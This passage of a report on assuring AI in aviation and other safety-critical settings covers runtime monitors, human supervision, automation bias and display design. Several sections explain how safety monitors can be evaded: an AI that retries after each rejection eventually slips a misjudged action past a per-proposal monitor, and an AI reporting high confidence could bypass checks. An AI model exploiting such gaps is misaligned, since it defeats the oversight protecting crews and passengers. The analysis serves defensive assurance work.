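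Learned components can behave unexpectedly. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a formal analysis of a Boeing network for avoiding other aircraft. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Collins has demonstrated a monitor and a backup planner around a collision-avoidance network, and its test cases included a deliberately defective network. The presentation gives no success rates, so it shows the design but not how well it works.

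Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, set out mathematically when the claim is true. They show that a common type of monitor fails at step 2. This monitor tests each proposal separately, using noisy measurements, and wrongly admits a bad one 5% of the time. The risk sounds like 5%, but many AI systems try again after a rejection, and the equipment carries out the first proposal that passes. If every proposal is bad and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that one gets through within *k* tries is

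1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50.

Suppose the drone has to cross a row of trees and every gap is too narrow. The monitor measures each gap separately and has a 5% chance of judging a narrow one wide enough. An AI that tries one gap after another will probably find one that the monitor has misjudged, without intending to deceive it. Retrying is normal with language models. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes RvLLM, which checks a model's answers against safety rules and retries or gives no answer when a check fails.

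The size of the effect depends on how the monitor's errors are related. If one miscalibrated sensor makes the monitor misjudge either all the gaps or none, the risk stays at 5% however many gaps the AI tries. If the errors never coincide, the risk reaches 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. A designer who doesn't know which case applies could allow only ten tries and reduce the false-admission rate to 0.5%, which keeps the total risk for that decision at 5% or less. However, the stricter monitor will also reject more good proposals.

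### Certifying the whole set

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to work out the whole set of admissible actions before considering any proposal. The 5% then limits the probability that the set contains any bad action. The AI can make a thousand proposals without raising the risk, because each one is already either in the set or not. They prove that a limit on admitting bad actions holds for every possible AI if and only if the monitor controls the probability that the set contains one.

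To build a set of safe actions, the monitor first uses its sensors to estimate a range of situations that very probably includes the true one. It then admits only actions that are safe throughout that range. If it estimates that a drone is between 11 and 13 metres from a fence, it assumes 11 metres. The range must contain the true value of every measured quantity at once. If the monitor takes 13 independent measurements and each has a 95% chance of being within its margin of error, the chance that all 13 are is only 51%.

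The second stage can be ordinary deterministic arithmetic, which adds no statistical risk. The probability of an accident during a mission is then at most

Γ + η

where Γ is the probability that the true situation is ever outside the estimated range, and η is the risk that remains in the design work, including the proof that the fallback works. Neither depends on which AI is installed, provided that engineers have shown that both hold for any AI. That is a demanding condition. Margins from conformal prediction, for example, may not satisfy it if engineers calibrated them on flights by one AI, because another AI could take the drone into different situations. The monitor also can't skip a check when the AI reports high confidence, since an AI that always did so would have a way round it.

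A safety argument that multiplies the AI's failure rate by the share of failures the monitor misses doesn't meet this standard, because the result depends on the AI. If the monitor misses one failure in a million and a new version of the AI fails on every run, the system fails once in a million runs, which is 1,000 times too often for a function allowed one failure in a billion runs. Developers would therefore have to test each new version before using it. To leave the AI out of the argument, they would need a monitor that lets through a bad action at most once in a billion runs, however bad the AI is.

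Even with such a monitor, the quality of the AI matters to the operator. A poor AI triggers the fallback more often, so a delivery drone could remain safe but land in fields too often to be useful.

### Situations that look alike

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every monitor, however well designed. Suppose a hospital robot's sensors give the same readings for an open doorway and a clean glass door. Driving forward is safe in the first case and dangerous in the second. Let α be the probability that the monitor admits the action when it is dangerous, and β the probability that it blocks the action when it is safe. Let δ measure how well the readings distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

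α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the readings are identical in both situations, δ is 0, and a monitor that admits the dangerous action only 1% of the time must block the safe one at least 99% of the time. At δ = 0.5, it must still block the safe one at least 49% of the time. No monitor can be both reliable and useful when two situations look alike to its sensors but need different decisions. Taking more readings with the same sensors doesn't help if the readings never differ between the two situations.

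Engineers can still operate the robot safely. They can keep it out of buildings with glass doors, or add a sensor that detects glass. The robot can also use an action that is safe whether or not there is glass in its path, such as moving so slowly that touching the glass does no harm. Otherwise it has to stop. Wan and colleagues assume a single monitor on a single control path, and they don't specify how engineers should work out which actions are safe.

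### Checking a language model's steps in an emergency

The drone's monitor had only to compare distances. A monitor for the cockpit assistant, the language model that answers questions from an aircraft's manuals, has a harder task if the assistant also proposes steps of an abnormal procedure, the checklist a crew follows when something goes wrong. Suppose the gauges show much less fuel in the left tank than in the right. A simplified checklist for this imbalance might be:

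1. Compare the total fuel with the expected amount to rule out a leak.
2. Open the crossfeed valve, so that either tank can supply both engines.
3. Turn off the pumps in the emptier tank, so that both engines use the fuller one.
4. When the levels match, turn the pumps back on and close the valve.

If the left engine's fuel line is leaking, the crew needs a different checklist, because opening the valve could drain the right tank as well.

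The assistant's proposals need a fixed format so that a program can check them. The assistant could fill in a record with the checklist, the step, the readings it relied on and an explanation. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses records of this kind to evaluate language models' advice for a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Its rules check whether the record is complete, the evidence is current, the advice deals with the relevant hazard, the system has the authority to propose the action, and the physical consequences are acceptable. A proposal that fails any check is rejected. Waiting, asking for verification and referring the decision to someone else count as valid proposals. ADMITBench evaluates advice offline and doesn't guard a working plant, but a cockpit monitor could apply similar rules using the approved checklists and the aircraft's sensors.

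| Assistant's output | What the monitor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the fuel computer | No approved checklist has this step | Rejected |
| Turn off the pumps in the right tank | The checklist specifies the emptier tank, which is the left one | Rejected |
| Turn off the left pumps with the crossfeed valve closed | Step 2 is not complete | Rejected |
| Open the valve, based on a fuel reading from ten minutes ago | The reading is out of date | Rejected |
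| Open the valve during a leak too small for step 1 to reveal | The step and the readings fit the imbalance checklist | Admitted |
| The right step with a wrong explanation | The step is correct, and no rule covers the explanation | Admitted |
| No mention of a second failure | There is no proposal to check | No response |

The monitor handles variation in the assistant's wording well because it checks only the record against the checklist and the sensors. It also rejects an invented step however often the assistant retries, because it looks the step up rather than estimating a probability. But an assistant that retries after each rejection may eventually propose a step that passes the rules but belongs to the wrong checklist.

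Engineers can reduce that danger with a rule for step 1. Suppose the aircraft took off with 10,000 kilograms of fuel, the engines have burned 4,000 and the gauges show 5,400. With 600 kilograms missing, the monitor blocks the crossfeed step. But early in the leak, only 60 kilograms might be missing, and if the gauges can be wrong by 200, the leak looks like an imbalance. The limit that Wan and colleagues proved then applies. If the imbalance isn't urgent, the safest course is to leave the valve closed and compare the figures again later.

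This works only because someone foresaw that the two problems could be confused. A company that wrote such rules for every pair of checklists would in effect have built a conventional diagnostic system and have much less need for a language model.

Explanations are even harder to check. Misra and colleagues warn that an explanation can sound credible even when the action is unsafe, and they never let an explanation override a failed check. A wrong explanation can also do harm when the action is correct. If the assistant proposes the right step but adds that the fuel gauge is probably faulty, the crew may ignore the next low-fuel warning. The monitor has no general way to check such sentences. Engineers could display only the approved wording of each step, but that would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

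The monitor can miss omissions because it reacts to proposals. Engineers can have it track the checklist, so that it rejects step 2 if the crew hasn't done step 1. But it won't detect that the assistant has failed to mention an unrelated problem, such as falling cabin pressure, so the aircraft's conventional alerts have to keep working independently. The assistant's fallback is the ordinary checklist, which crews already use.

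Checking a step only when the assistant proposes it isn't enough. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can cover everything, because the information needed for the checks becomes available at different times. Engineers can decide in advance which steps the cockpit assistant may propose, and the monitor can check the sensors when the assistant proposes one. No one can confirm that the valve opened until the step has been carried out.

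Checking is easier when there is plenty of time. In December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 metres and then 246 metres on Mars along routes planned by generative AI, NASA reports. Engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified over 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that they also reviewed the route themselves and adjusted the path at a narrow section, because ground-level images the model hadn't received gave a clearer view of the sand ripples beside it. The rover could safely wait while the engineers checked the plan, but a crew that is losing fuel has much less time.

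### Functions with no fallback or no rule

Some functions have no safe state to fall back on. In the runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied, rejecting a wrong estimate helps only if something else can steer the aircraft. If that system could steer well enough for the whole landing run, the neural network would add little. Runtime assurance is most useful when the fallback has an easier task than the AI, as when a drone only has to stop.

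For other functions, engineers can't express the safety rule as a calculation. They can do this for "stay behind the fence" but not for "report every tumour in this scan". A monitor that could identify which scans contained tumours would itself be a diagnostic system, and probably a trained one.

Sometimes the rule is easy to write but the monitor can't get trustworthy information to apply it. To enforce the rule that a car must not hit a pedestrian, the monitor needs the pedestrians' locations, which often come from a neural network. F3269 requires a separate component to check unassured data before the monitor uses it. That component can reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, but it can't detect a pedestrian the network has missed at a crossing unless another sensor, such as radar, picks up the person. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report "unknown" when it is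 too uncertain. The monitor can then slow the car down, but it gets no such warning when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

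## Whether a human supervisor counts as a safeguard

When engineers can't write a rule for a safety monitor, they often rely on a person to check the AI's output. For example, a pilot reads the assistant's answer before acting on it, or a radiologist looks at the scan as well as the software's assessment. The protection this gives depends on what the person is allowed to change and what they actually notice and correct.

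### EASA's scale of authority

EASA orders its three levels of AI by who decides and who can intervene. Its guidance divides each level in two, and EASA (2026) describes a Level 0 below them in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with the AI |
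| 1A | Organises or adds to the information a person receives | Decides and acts with full authority |
| 1B | Suggests options, such as a radio frequency | Chooses between them with full authority |
| 2A | Carries out directed tasks, such as an automatic landing | Monitors everything and can override it |
| 2B | Shares tasks and decisions, like a virtual co-pilot | Has partial authority but can intervene in any decision |
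| 3A | Decides and acts, for example by flying one drone in a fleet | Intervenes only when safety requires it, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Has no role during the operation |

A cockpit assistant that only finds passages in the manuals would be at EASA's Level 1A. If it also proposed the next step for a fuel imbalance, it would be at Level 1B. If it opened the crossfeed valve itself once the pilot agreed, it would probably move to Level 2A. EASA gives each system one fixed level, based on the most it can do, and tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher level.

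The level helps determine how much evidence an applicant must produce. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that safety impact is another criterion. EASA considers that the person remains accountable at Levels 1 and 2, as today, but expects Level 3 to need separate rules on accountability.

The scale describes what people are allowed to do, which can differ from what they do in practice. A pilot who accepts every suggestion from a Level 1B system is in effect letting the system decide. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

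### What the argument assumes

A common safety argument holds that the AI only advises and a person remains responsible, so an AI error can't cause harm by itself. For this to be true, several things must hold whenever the AI makes a dangerous error:

1. The person has enough information to see that the output is wrong.
2. There is time to notice the error and correct it.
3. The person has the skill and the authority to correct it.
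4. The person does in fact disagree with the AI.
5. The person doesn't make the same mistake in the same cases.

If each condition holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones hold, the person catches 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the errors.

Responsibility alone doesn't make a human supervisor a safeguard. It determines who answers for an accident and may make people more careful, but it can't give them information or time they don't have.

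Conventional certification also relies on crews, but the system is expected to alert them to failures. A failed pump can trigger a warning light, whereas a language model that gives the wrong fuel procedure usually triggers no warning, and its wrong answer may read like a right one. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), no amount of theoretical training will enable pilots to follow an AI's reasoning unless the system explains it. Even then, pilots need some way to tell whether the explanation is true.

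### Assumed responses and the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone on board. On both flights, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, but its safety assessment also relied on the pilots as a backup.

The pilots had a procedure for overriding MCAS, and Boeing's hazard assessments assumed that they would recognise the problem and respond correctly. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found that the pilots' responses did not match this assumption. Aerospace America reports that the crews faced several alerts and indications at once, which can increase workload, and that this combination did not prompt them to carry out the procedure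 immediately. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond with all the alerts present.

The FAA's guidance had allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. The NTSB called for better methods of checking the assumptions. For an AI system, a realistic check would include other problems that occur at the same time. A blocked sensor might give the AI a bad input, set off three unrelated warnings and remove a reading that the crew needs to catch the AI's mistake.

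### Monitoring and the Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

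The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that it did not identify her as a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

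At a constant 39 mph, a car covers about 98 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop. An attentive operator who saw the pedestrian when the software first detected her could have stopped in time, though in the dark the operator might have seen her later. But an operator who waited for the software to recognise the danger would have had only 21 metres left, and the car would have reached the pedestrian before the operator touched the brake. Supervision could work here only if the operator watched the road continuously.

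IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the car's operator looked away from the road for at least five seconds directly before the collision. According to METRO Magazine, the NTSB determined that the immediate cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system while distracted by her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber banned phones and had a policy of random checks on operators, but couldn't show investigators when it had carried out any phone checks.

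It was clear who was responsible for watching the road, but this didn't protect the pedestrian. The crash is a single case with an unusually inattentive operator, so it can't show how often supervisors stop watching, only what can happen when a design has no other defence against inattention.

### Skill and vigilance

Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* why better automation can make the remaining human job harder. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. This includes monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

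Even well-motivated people find monitoring difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The problem was already known from wartime radar operators, who missed signals if they worked too long.

Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice. An operator who normally watches may have to take control when something is already going wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also pointed out that a person can't properly check a computer's decisions as they happen if engineers use the computer because it decides faster or takes more into account than a person can.

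A supervisor who handles 200 cases a year will have about two errors a year to practise on if the AI is wrong once in 100 cases. If developers reduce the error rate to one in 10,000, the supervisor will meet an error once in 50 years on average, which is longer than most careers. But an organisation with 10,000 such supervisors will still have about 200 errors a year, and nearly all of those errors will reach someone who has never had to correct one.

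In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to consider the risk of de-skilling (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). Training can replace some of the lost practice, but it also has to keep people able to do the task without the AI. A pilot who has forgotten where to find a procedure in the manual cannot easily check an assistant that quotes it.

### Whether people disagree with a wrong AI

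Even people with time and skill may accept an error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this in 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

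| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, praises the study's design but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Because the study didn't test a real product, advances in AI since 2023 don't by themselves make the result obsolete. The study doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion.

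Newer trials have used real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

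The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The flawed set contained errors in only half the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

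That comparison is with good advice, so some of the loss may come from missing out on help. To measure how far wrong advice misleads people, researchers need to know what those people would have decided without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to measuring this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An assistant built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen group of consultations.

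Overall, the assistant helped. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they had seen it and 38.8% if they hadn't. This suggests that the wrong suggestion misled some doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). At least one researcher was affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

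Some evidence from practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial with real patients in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors evidently weren't simply copying its assessments. However, the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

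### Whether the pair does better than the AI alone

Doctors can improve with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23), where *g* is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

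When people outperformed the AI, a person and the AI working together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the pair with 90%. In the same experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the pair with 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

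These experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they can't show how people work with current models. Neither can *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4 with physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, the less favourable case in the older data may have become more common.

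A supervisor can also introduce errors by overruling the AI when it is right. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly replaces. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Supervision reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor makes wrong. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the supervisor corrects half its errors, *f* must be below 2.6%. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the supervisor still corrects half its errors, *f* must be below 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

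A better average for the AI is not enough reason to remove the supervisor, because a safety assessment also considers how bad each error is. If a pilot rejects a correct suggestion to start descending and the aircraft lands five minutes late, that delay is worth accepting if the pilot also catches a suggestion to descend into a mountain. Average accuracy counts the pilot's error and the AI's error equally, so it can make useful supervision look harmful. It can also make bad supervision look harmless if the errors that people miss are the severe ones.

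### How shared errors shrink the credit

An applicant might try to claim credit for a supervisor by multiplying error rates. Suppose the AI is wrong in one case in 1,000, and a person working alone would be wrong in one in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 100,000, so supervision makes the system 100 times safer. If the errors are correlated, the probability that both are wrong is

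*ah* + ρ√[*a*(1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *h*)]

where *a* is the AI's error rate, *h* is the person's and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table assumes that an error gets through whenever both are wrong.

| Correlation | AI errors the person misses | Errors that get through | Improvement over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 4% | 1 in 24,000 | 24 times |
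| 0.05 | 17% | 1 in 6,000 | 6 times |
| 0.1 | 32% | 1 in 3,100 | 3 times |
| 0.2 | 64% | 1 in 1,600 | 1.6 times |
| 0.3 | 95% | 1 in 1,050 | 1.05 times |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes 97% of the claimed improvement, because the AI's errors are rare. A person can have an excellent record overall and still fail in most of the few cases where the AI needs correcting.

A supervisor and an AI can make the same error because some cases are hard for everyone. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors who had not seen the assistant's suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of the cases it got wrong. The figure rose to 55.8% when doctors saw the suggestion, so displaying it may add to the shared errors. If a supervisor missed 55.8% of an AI's errors, supervision would make the system only 1.8 times safer. The real improvement could be smaller, because a doctor who rejects the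 AI's diagnosis may choose another wrong one, or larger, because the researchers deliberately used difficult cases.

In the mammography test, the very experienced radiologists were wrong on 17.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 54.5% when it was wrong. An applicant who assumed that the radiologists' errors were independent of the AI's would expect 17.7% in both cases, and so would overestimate the protection the radiologists provide. The correlation between the two sets of errors works out at about 0.37 for this group and 0.56 for the inexperienced one. In this test, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so these values don't transfer directly to a product that rarely fails.

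If an AI made a potentially catastrophic error once in 100,000 flight hours, the crew would have to miss no more than one error in 10,000 to reach aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. None of these experiments suggests that people are that reliable, though none tested flight crews. The FAA judges a crew's response only as achievable or not. This avoids false precision, but it would treat a crew that misses 5% of errors the same as one that misses 0.1% if the assessors considered both responses achievable.

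### When crews do catch errors

Defenders of human supervision can reply that trained crews often catch errors, and that the experiments put people at an unfair disadvantage. Many participants had only a short written case or a conversation, plus an AI's opinion about it, whereas a pilot has instruments, a colleague, the view outside and years of practice at comparing them.

A human supervisor can be a safeguard when they have information that doesn't depend on the AI. For example, the Perseverance rover's engineers could correct its AI-planned route because they had images that the model lacked. A pilot can check an assistant's statement that the left tank is low against the fuel gauge. But if the assistant relies on the same gauge, the two will agree even when the gauge is wrong.

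A human supervisor is also a better safeguard when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A mechanic can check a quoted torque setting in seconds if the assistant shows the page it came from. Checking that the assistant hasn't left out a relevant warning may require reading the whole chapter, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. EASA similarly holds that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should be qualified in proportion to the risk if people rely on its output without such a check.

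People also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When participants received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, the human–AI pairs tended to do better than either partner alone (*g* = 0.3, though the range of plausible values included zero). When they received explanations but not the correct answers, the pairs did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31). Berger and colleagues caution that none of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

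A simulator can provide such feedback within minutes, while a radiologist may wait months to learn about a missed cancer. Extra information during the task can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1 in which three of six recommendations contained planted errors. Physicians who saw the model's general accuracy record and a rating of each recommendation by three other language models scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

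An applicant who wants to count the crew as a safeguard could measure how often crews catch the AI's errors. Suppose 60 crews each fly a realistic simulator session with one planted AI error, and all 60 correct it. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is then about 5%, which would support a claim that the crew reduces uncorrected errors of that kind by a factor of up to 20. The sessions would have to include the alarms and workload that accompany the error in service. Crews who know they are in a simulator are also probably more suspicious than crews at the end of a quiet night flight.

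## Designing displays, alerts and controls for outputs that vary

How often people catch an AI's errors depends partly on what the equipment shows them and lets them do. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* traces this idea to the Second World War, when Alphonse Chapanis, an army lieutenant, showed that much of what people called pilot error stemmed from cockpit design. In one design, the landing gear control was next to the bomb release, which led to several tragic mistakes on landing. Designers could fix that by moving the control, because it then stayed in its new place. If a language model writes part of a display, the crucial words may be in a different place the next time or missing altogether.

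### Where variation conflicts with existing rules

Section 25.1302 of the American and European rules for large aircraft covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. Any equipment behaviour that matters to the pilots' task must be "predictable and unambiguous", and pilots must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. The design must also help them manage their own errors as far as practicable.

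The wording can vary without conflict as long as it doesn't change what the crew would do. A crew can cope with "The left tank is low" on one flight and "Low fuel in the left tank" on the next. But "Descend to 3,000 feet" is an instruction, while "You can descend to 3,000 feet" sounds like permission, which only air traffic control can give. Leaving out "if the runway is wet" from some answers also changes what the crew would do. An applicant therefore has to sort outputs by the action they would lead to, which a word-for-word comparison can't do.

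Section 25.1322 covers alerts and leaves less room for variation. It sets three levels of urgency: warnings need an immediate response, cautions need immediate attention and a later response, and advisories may need a later response. Alerts must clear when the problem ends, and designers must minimise false and unnecessary ones. If a language model rated the urgency of a fuel problem once a second and picked the wrong level at random 1% of the time, it would be wrong about three times during a five-minute problem. Each time, the alert would change colour and back. Conventional software should therefore decide whether to raise an alert and how urgent it is. A model could still add background information elsewhere on the screen.

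In nuclear control rooms, outputs that vary conflict with the design process. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a document called NUREG-0711 to review how a plant's designers have dealt with human factors. The designers analyse each task to find out what information operators need, build displays to provide it, and then have crews work through scenarios in a simulator of the finished control room. If a model writes some of the display text afresh each time, the crews will have tested only a sample of what operators will read.

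Under IEC 62366-1, the usability engineering standard for medical devices, manufacturers identify the situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm, then watch representative users handle those situations with the final design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If one output in 20 is misleading and each participant sees one output, there is a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) that none of the 15 sees a misleading one. Henry and Forton (2026) report that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices contains fairly extensive advice on interface design, the risks of misuse and validation testing.

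### What EASA asks for

EASA's human-factors guidance depends on how much authority the AI has. For a Level 1A system, which only organises information, applicants should use the existing interface requirements. At Level 2, where the AI also acts, EASA expects to adapt those requirements and add new ones on how people and the AI divide the work.

The most ambitious objectives are for Level 2B, where the AI shares decisions with a pilot or air traffic controller. The system should keep its own record of the situation, which EASA calls a "situation representation" to avoid personifying the AI. It should propose a better plan if the user has fixed on a poor one, and be able to process the user's rejection of that proposal. When something fails, it should identify the cause and describe the consequences. For example, an AI that radios instructions to aircraft should detect that the transmitter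 has failed and that nobody is receiving the instructions.

EASA wants a Level 2B system to detect poor decisions by the user in time-critical situations, and suggests signs such as stress in the voice. This objective is hard to reconcile with the rule on unnecessary alerts. Suppose one decision in 100 in these situations is poor, and the system flags 90% of the poor decisions but also 5% of the good ones. In 10,000 decisions it would raise 90 justified alerts and 495 unjustified ones. About 85% of its alerts would therefore interrupt a pilot who was right, and crews would soon learn to ignore the system.

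These objectives come from Issue 02 of EASA's guidance. The proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, include a provision on human-centred design, DS.AI.170. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary for drone operators, the provision covers explanations during operation, shared situational awareness, changes in who does which task, and error management. The wording could still change. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments.

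Proposed Issue 03 covers cases where people aren't watching at all. mefby describes two arrangements for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" monitors instead of a person. A person in remote oversight hasn't followed the flight, so they need to learn from the alert what the aircraft is doing, what has gone wrong and how much time is left. Remote oversight also provides no protection against errors that the system doesn't detect.

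The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It also objected that an AI system may stop answering at the edge of its operational domain, or invent a solution without telling the user that it has done so.

*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) advises designers of the US FAA's own systems for air traffic control and maintenance. It concentrates on tools that raise alerts, help to diagnose faults or recommend plans.

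### Fixing the layout and the numbers

A template limits variation to a few fields. The cockpit assistant could return only a checklist number and a step number, and conventional software would then display the approved text, always in the same place. If the manual has 300 checklists with an average of 12 steps, there are 3,600 possible screens. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each could read them all in 120 hours, but nobody could read every paragraph that a language model might write.

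The drawback is that a wrong checklist in approved wording looks just like the right one, whereas free text might have contained an odd phrase that made the pilot suspicious. The screen should therefore also show the readings that led to the choice, so that the pilot can check the choice against them.

A model can miscopy a digit or repeat an old reading, so designers can have it write a placeholder, such as "left tank quantity", which the display software replaces with the current value from the gauge. If the aircraft burns 40 kilograms a minute from that tank, a figure written by the model would be 200 kilograms too high after five minutes, while the live value would still be correct. The software should also add the label, because the model could otherwise put the right tank's reading in a sentence about the left tank.

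None of this checks the reasoning around the number. In "2,200 kilograms is enough to reach Lisbon", the conclusion may be wrong even if the quantity is correct. The display should also name its data source where that matters. EASA gives the example of two pilots who need to know whether they are using the same weather source.

### Showing disagreement

Variation can help users spot answers that may be wrong. Software can put the same question to the model several times, group the answers by meaning and show the user whether they agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested a measure of this kind in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the measure rated the wrong one as more uncertain 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

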